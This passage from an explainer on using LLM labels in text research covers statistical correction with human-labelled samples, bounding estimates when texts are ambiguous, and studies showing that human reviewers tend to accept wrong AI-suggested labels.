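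In Baumann and colleagues' study, tests based on 1,000 human labels alone had an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that used an LLM. In the forum example, by contrast, the correction did slightly better than human labels alone. One likely reason for the difference is that Baumann and colleagues' datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, and often far fewer, so the LLM could add relatively little to 1,000 human labels. LLM labels may be more useful in a collection of millions of texts, or if they match the human labels more closely.

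The correction formula sets no limit on sample size, although Stolwijk and colleagues object that correction works only for small and medium-sized samples. A set of 500 human labels removes the bias from a million posts as well as from 10,000. With a million posts, however, the precision of the result depends almost entirely on those human labels, and labelling another million with the LLM would barely improve it.

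Correction also brings in any bias that the human annotators have. Suppose an LLM rightly marks 20% of the posts in a dialect as angry, but annotators who don't know the dialect mark 28%. A statistically sound correction will then move the estimate from the correct 20% to about 28%.

Even random human errors can affect the result. If annotators mislabel 10% of all posts at random, they will mark 26% as angry when the true share is 20% (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and correction will move the estimate to 26%. When researchers call the correction unbiased, they mean that on average it gives the same answer as having the same annotators label every text.

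### Leaving ambiguous texts undecided

The correction assumes that every text has one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose a method for texts that have more than one defensible label. The researcher calculates the result with every ambiguous text labelled negative, then again with every one labelled positive. The true answer lies between these two results, provided the clear texts are labelled correctly.

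Suppose that 150 of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous and that 240 of the other 850 are hostile. The share of hostile speeches is then between 24% and 39%. The 15-point gap equals the share of ambiguous speeches, so labelling more speeches won't narrow it. A clearer codebook might narrow it by making fewer speeches ambiguous.

People don't have to check every text for ambiguity. Several LLMs label the whole collection, and the researcher predicts that a text is ambiguous if they disagree about it. A person then judges a random sample, and the researcher corrects the predictions with the same formula as before:

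corrected ambiguity = predicted ambiguity + (sampled ÷ sampling probability) × (judged ambiguity − predicted ambiguity)

Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label can't be ruled out, because if people overlook an ambiguous text, the bounds may be too narrow and exclude the right answer. The drawback is that the bounds become wider than necessary when people wrongly call a clear text ambiguous.

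The bounds can be too wide to answer the question. Suppose another party's speeches have bounds of 34% and 49%. Both bounds are 10 points higher than the first party's, but the true rate could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 25 points higher. A researcher would have to report that they can't tell from the texts which party was more hostile. That may be frustrating, but it's better than a precise answer that depends on how someone happened to label the doubtful cases.

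The basic version of this method can also miss a bias that the LLMs share. If all the LLMs wrongly label a speech as hostile, the method predicts that the speech is unambiguous. A person who checks this prediction may agree with it because they think the speech is clearly not hostile. Since the check covers only ambiguity, the speech would keep the wrong label. Researchers therefore also need to compare the LLMs' labels with human ones.

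### Human review of machine labels

Many projects try to save effort by having people review a model's suggested labels instead of labelling texts from scratch. This works only if reviewers notice the model's errors.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested reviewers on an objective task. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as an AI's answer, though the researchers had chosen the figures and made some wrong. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with misspelt or invented digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table. But they corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules to notice. Most errors in sentiment or toxicity labels are probably more like this last kind, since there is no typing mistake to notice.

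A bonus for the most accurate participants made no real difference. Among participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong answers. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more right answers. Choosing reviewers who are enthusiastic about AI might therefore make a review less effective. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions raised or lowered accuracy.

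*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared crowdworkers who labelled text without suggestions with others who saw labels from GPT-4, either listed below the text or already highlighted on the screen. The crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic, and chose from 20 labels for the themes mentioned. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers used the labels that at least three of them had chosen.

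| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the increase in its F1 score came entirely from changes in the human labels. The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Basing decisions on data went from the rarest personal reason for vaccination decisions to one of the more common ones. Llama 3.1's suggested labels similarly raised its own F1 score from 0.44 to 0.79.

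People who saw the suggestions took longer per excerpt, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident that they had understood the task, but did no better on test questions with clear answers.

The reviewed labels were not necessarily worse. People may overlook some labels that apply when they have 20 to remember, and the suggestions may have reminded them. Schroeder and colleagues had no outside criterion to test whether this explained the increase. The participants were crowdworkers, and specialists might be more willing to reject a suggestion.

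A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because all the reviewers see the same suggestion. The labels can even look more reliable, because the suggestion makes reviewers agree more often. When people worked without suggestions, all five chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that errors are more systematic when people review machine labels and more random when they label texts from scratch, so reviewing may reduce noise but add bias.

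People also have to label the sample used for a correction without seeing the classifier's labels, because the correction will miss any errors they accept. Suppose the people who label the 500 gamers' posts see the classifier's labels and accept 80% of the wrong ones. They will correct only 12 of the 60 false alarms and 2 of the 10 missed posts. The correction then removes (12 − 2) × 20 = 200 angry posts from the count instead of 1,000, and the estimate falls from 30% to 28%, when the true share is 20%.
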